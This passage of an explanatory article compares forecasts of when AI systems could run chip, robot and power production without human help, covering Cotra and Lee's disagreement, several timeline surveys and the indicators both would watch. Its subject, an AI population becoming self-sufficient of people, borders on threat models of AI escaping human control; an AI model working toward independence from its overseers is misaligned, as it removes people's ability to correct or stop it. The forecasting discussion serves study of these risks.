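Finally, superhuman researchers might find a route that needs few robots, such as tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Cotra told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that there is a pretty good chance the world will change as much by 2050 as it has since people were hunter-gatherers, which she compared to 10,000 years of progress in 25. Someone who expects that much change can't easily rule out new kinds of machine.

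Even a modest chance of such a route makes an early date noticeably more likely. Suppose robots had a 40% chance of making AI systems self-sufficient within ten years, and other routes had an independent 15% chance. The chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 − (0.60 × 0.85) = 49%

Their past mistakes may also explain some of the disagreement. Lee was too optimistic about sidewalk robots, while Cotra has tended to underestimate software. Her influential 2020 forecast of human-level AI centred on the 2050s, which was about 20 years too late according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year, the best AI systems would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. A model released soon afterwards already managed about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra (2026)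 wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. Neither lesson applies neatly to a world in which the robots are designed by AI systems far better than today's.

### Other forecasts, of other things

Several well-known forecasts give dates for "AGI" or something like it but leave out most of the physical work that Cotra and Lee argue about.

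In November Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. The AI Futures Project had said in August that its model doesn't include the automation of hardware research, although two of the forecasters adjusted their own dates to account for it. So a person could accept the group's forecast for office work and still agree with Lee about robots.

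Critics of the update think that real research is messier than it assumes. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) separates skill at running experiments that still work at larger scale from skill at judging whether a measured improvement is worth anything. The second is harder to check, so AI systems may learn it more slowly. That assumption moves the forecast date for AI that beats top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI systems complete much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. His argument resembles Lee's but also applies to software.

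The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects much slower progress. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 2047.

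The 20% chance that it doesn't happen by 2100 makes the overall median later than 2050. The total probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. This happens in about 2057 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065.

The institute ran the survey in April and May, before the November estimates of faster research. Its short-term forecasts already looked slow by then. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI systems would do 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time, but a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

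| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | All white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| ronbodkin | Beating top experts at virtually all such work | February 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Beating most professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Cotra | Parity in AI production | Mid-2032 |
| Redwood Research (Greenblatt) | Parity in AI production and war | Late 2034 |
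| Cotra in *Asterisk* | Self-sufficient AI population | About 2036 |
| Lee in *Asterisk* | Self-sufficient AI population | About 2076 |

Researchers in Japan addressed self-sufficiency more directly in 2023. They listed 21 technical challenges, in six areas, that an AI system would have to overcome to survive in the physical world. They then asked ChatGPT how difficult each one was, and its answers suggested that the hardware could take more than 100 years without human help, and much less with it. The list is useful, but the time estimates are weak evidence, because ChatGPT's knowledge ended in September 2021 and it was repeating common opinion, not measuring how fast each technology was improving. The researchers called the result provisional.

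### What they would watch

Cotra and Lee mostly agree on what would change their minds over the next two or three years. Both would track how many humanoid robots there are and what they can do. Lee would pay particular attention to the robots' cost and ease of repair. He said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong.

The number of humanoid robots is rising rapidly, though few do industrial work yet. Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend as a forecast, but they give it some weight because growth is faster than it was for many products at a similar stage and makers haven't yet invested much in automated production lines. There is much less evidence on repairs.

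Cotra wants to see a graph of how fast robot hands are improving. She also asks whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem would be cost, which usually falls as production grows. If not, engineers would still lack some basic knowledge, and more factories wouldn't help. She would expect longer timelines if general-purpose robotics stagnated.

She also wants someone to track which jobs people and machines do at TSMC, in power stations and in the rest of the stack. If machines aren't taking over more of these jobs, she will conclude that progress is slower than she thought. Lee would be less impressed if specialised machines were taking over these jobs, because he expects that to happen while people remain essential.

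None of these measures would show exactly when AI production reached adequacy. Cotra points out that nobody would bother to hand AI research over to AI systems that could only just manage it, and the same is true of a chip fab. The fab's owner could test for adequacy by sending the staff home for a month and counting the working chips produced, but the lost output would cost far more than the owner would gain from knowing the result.
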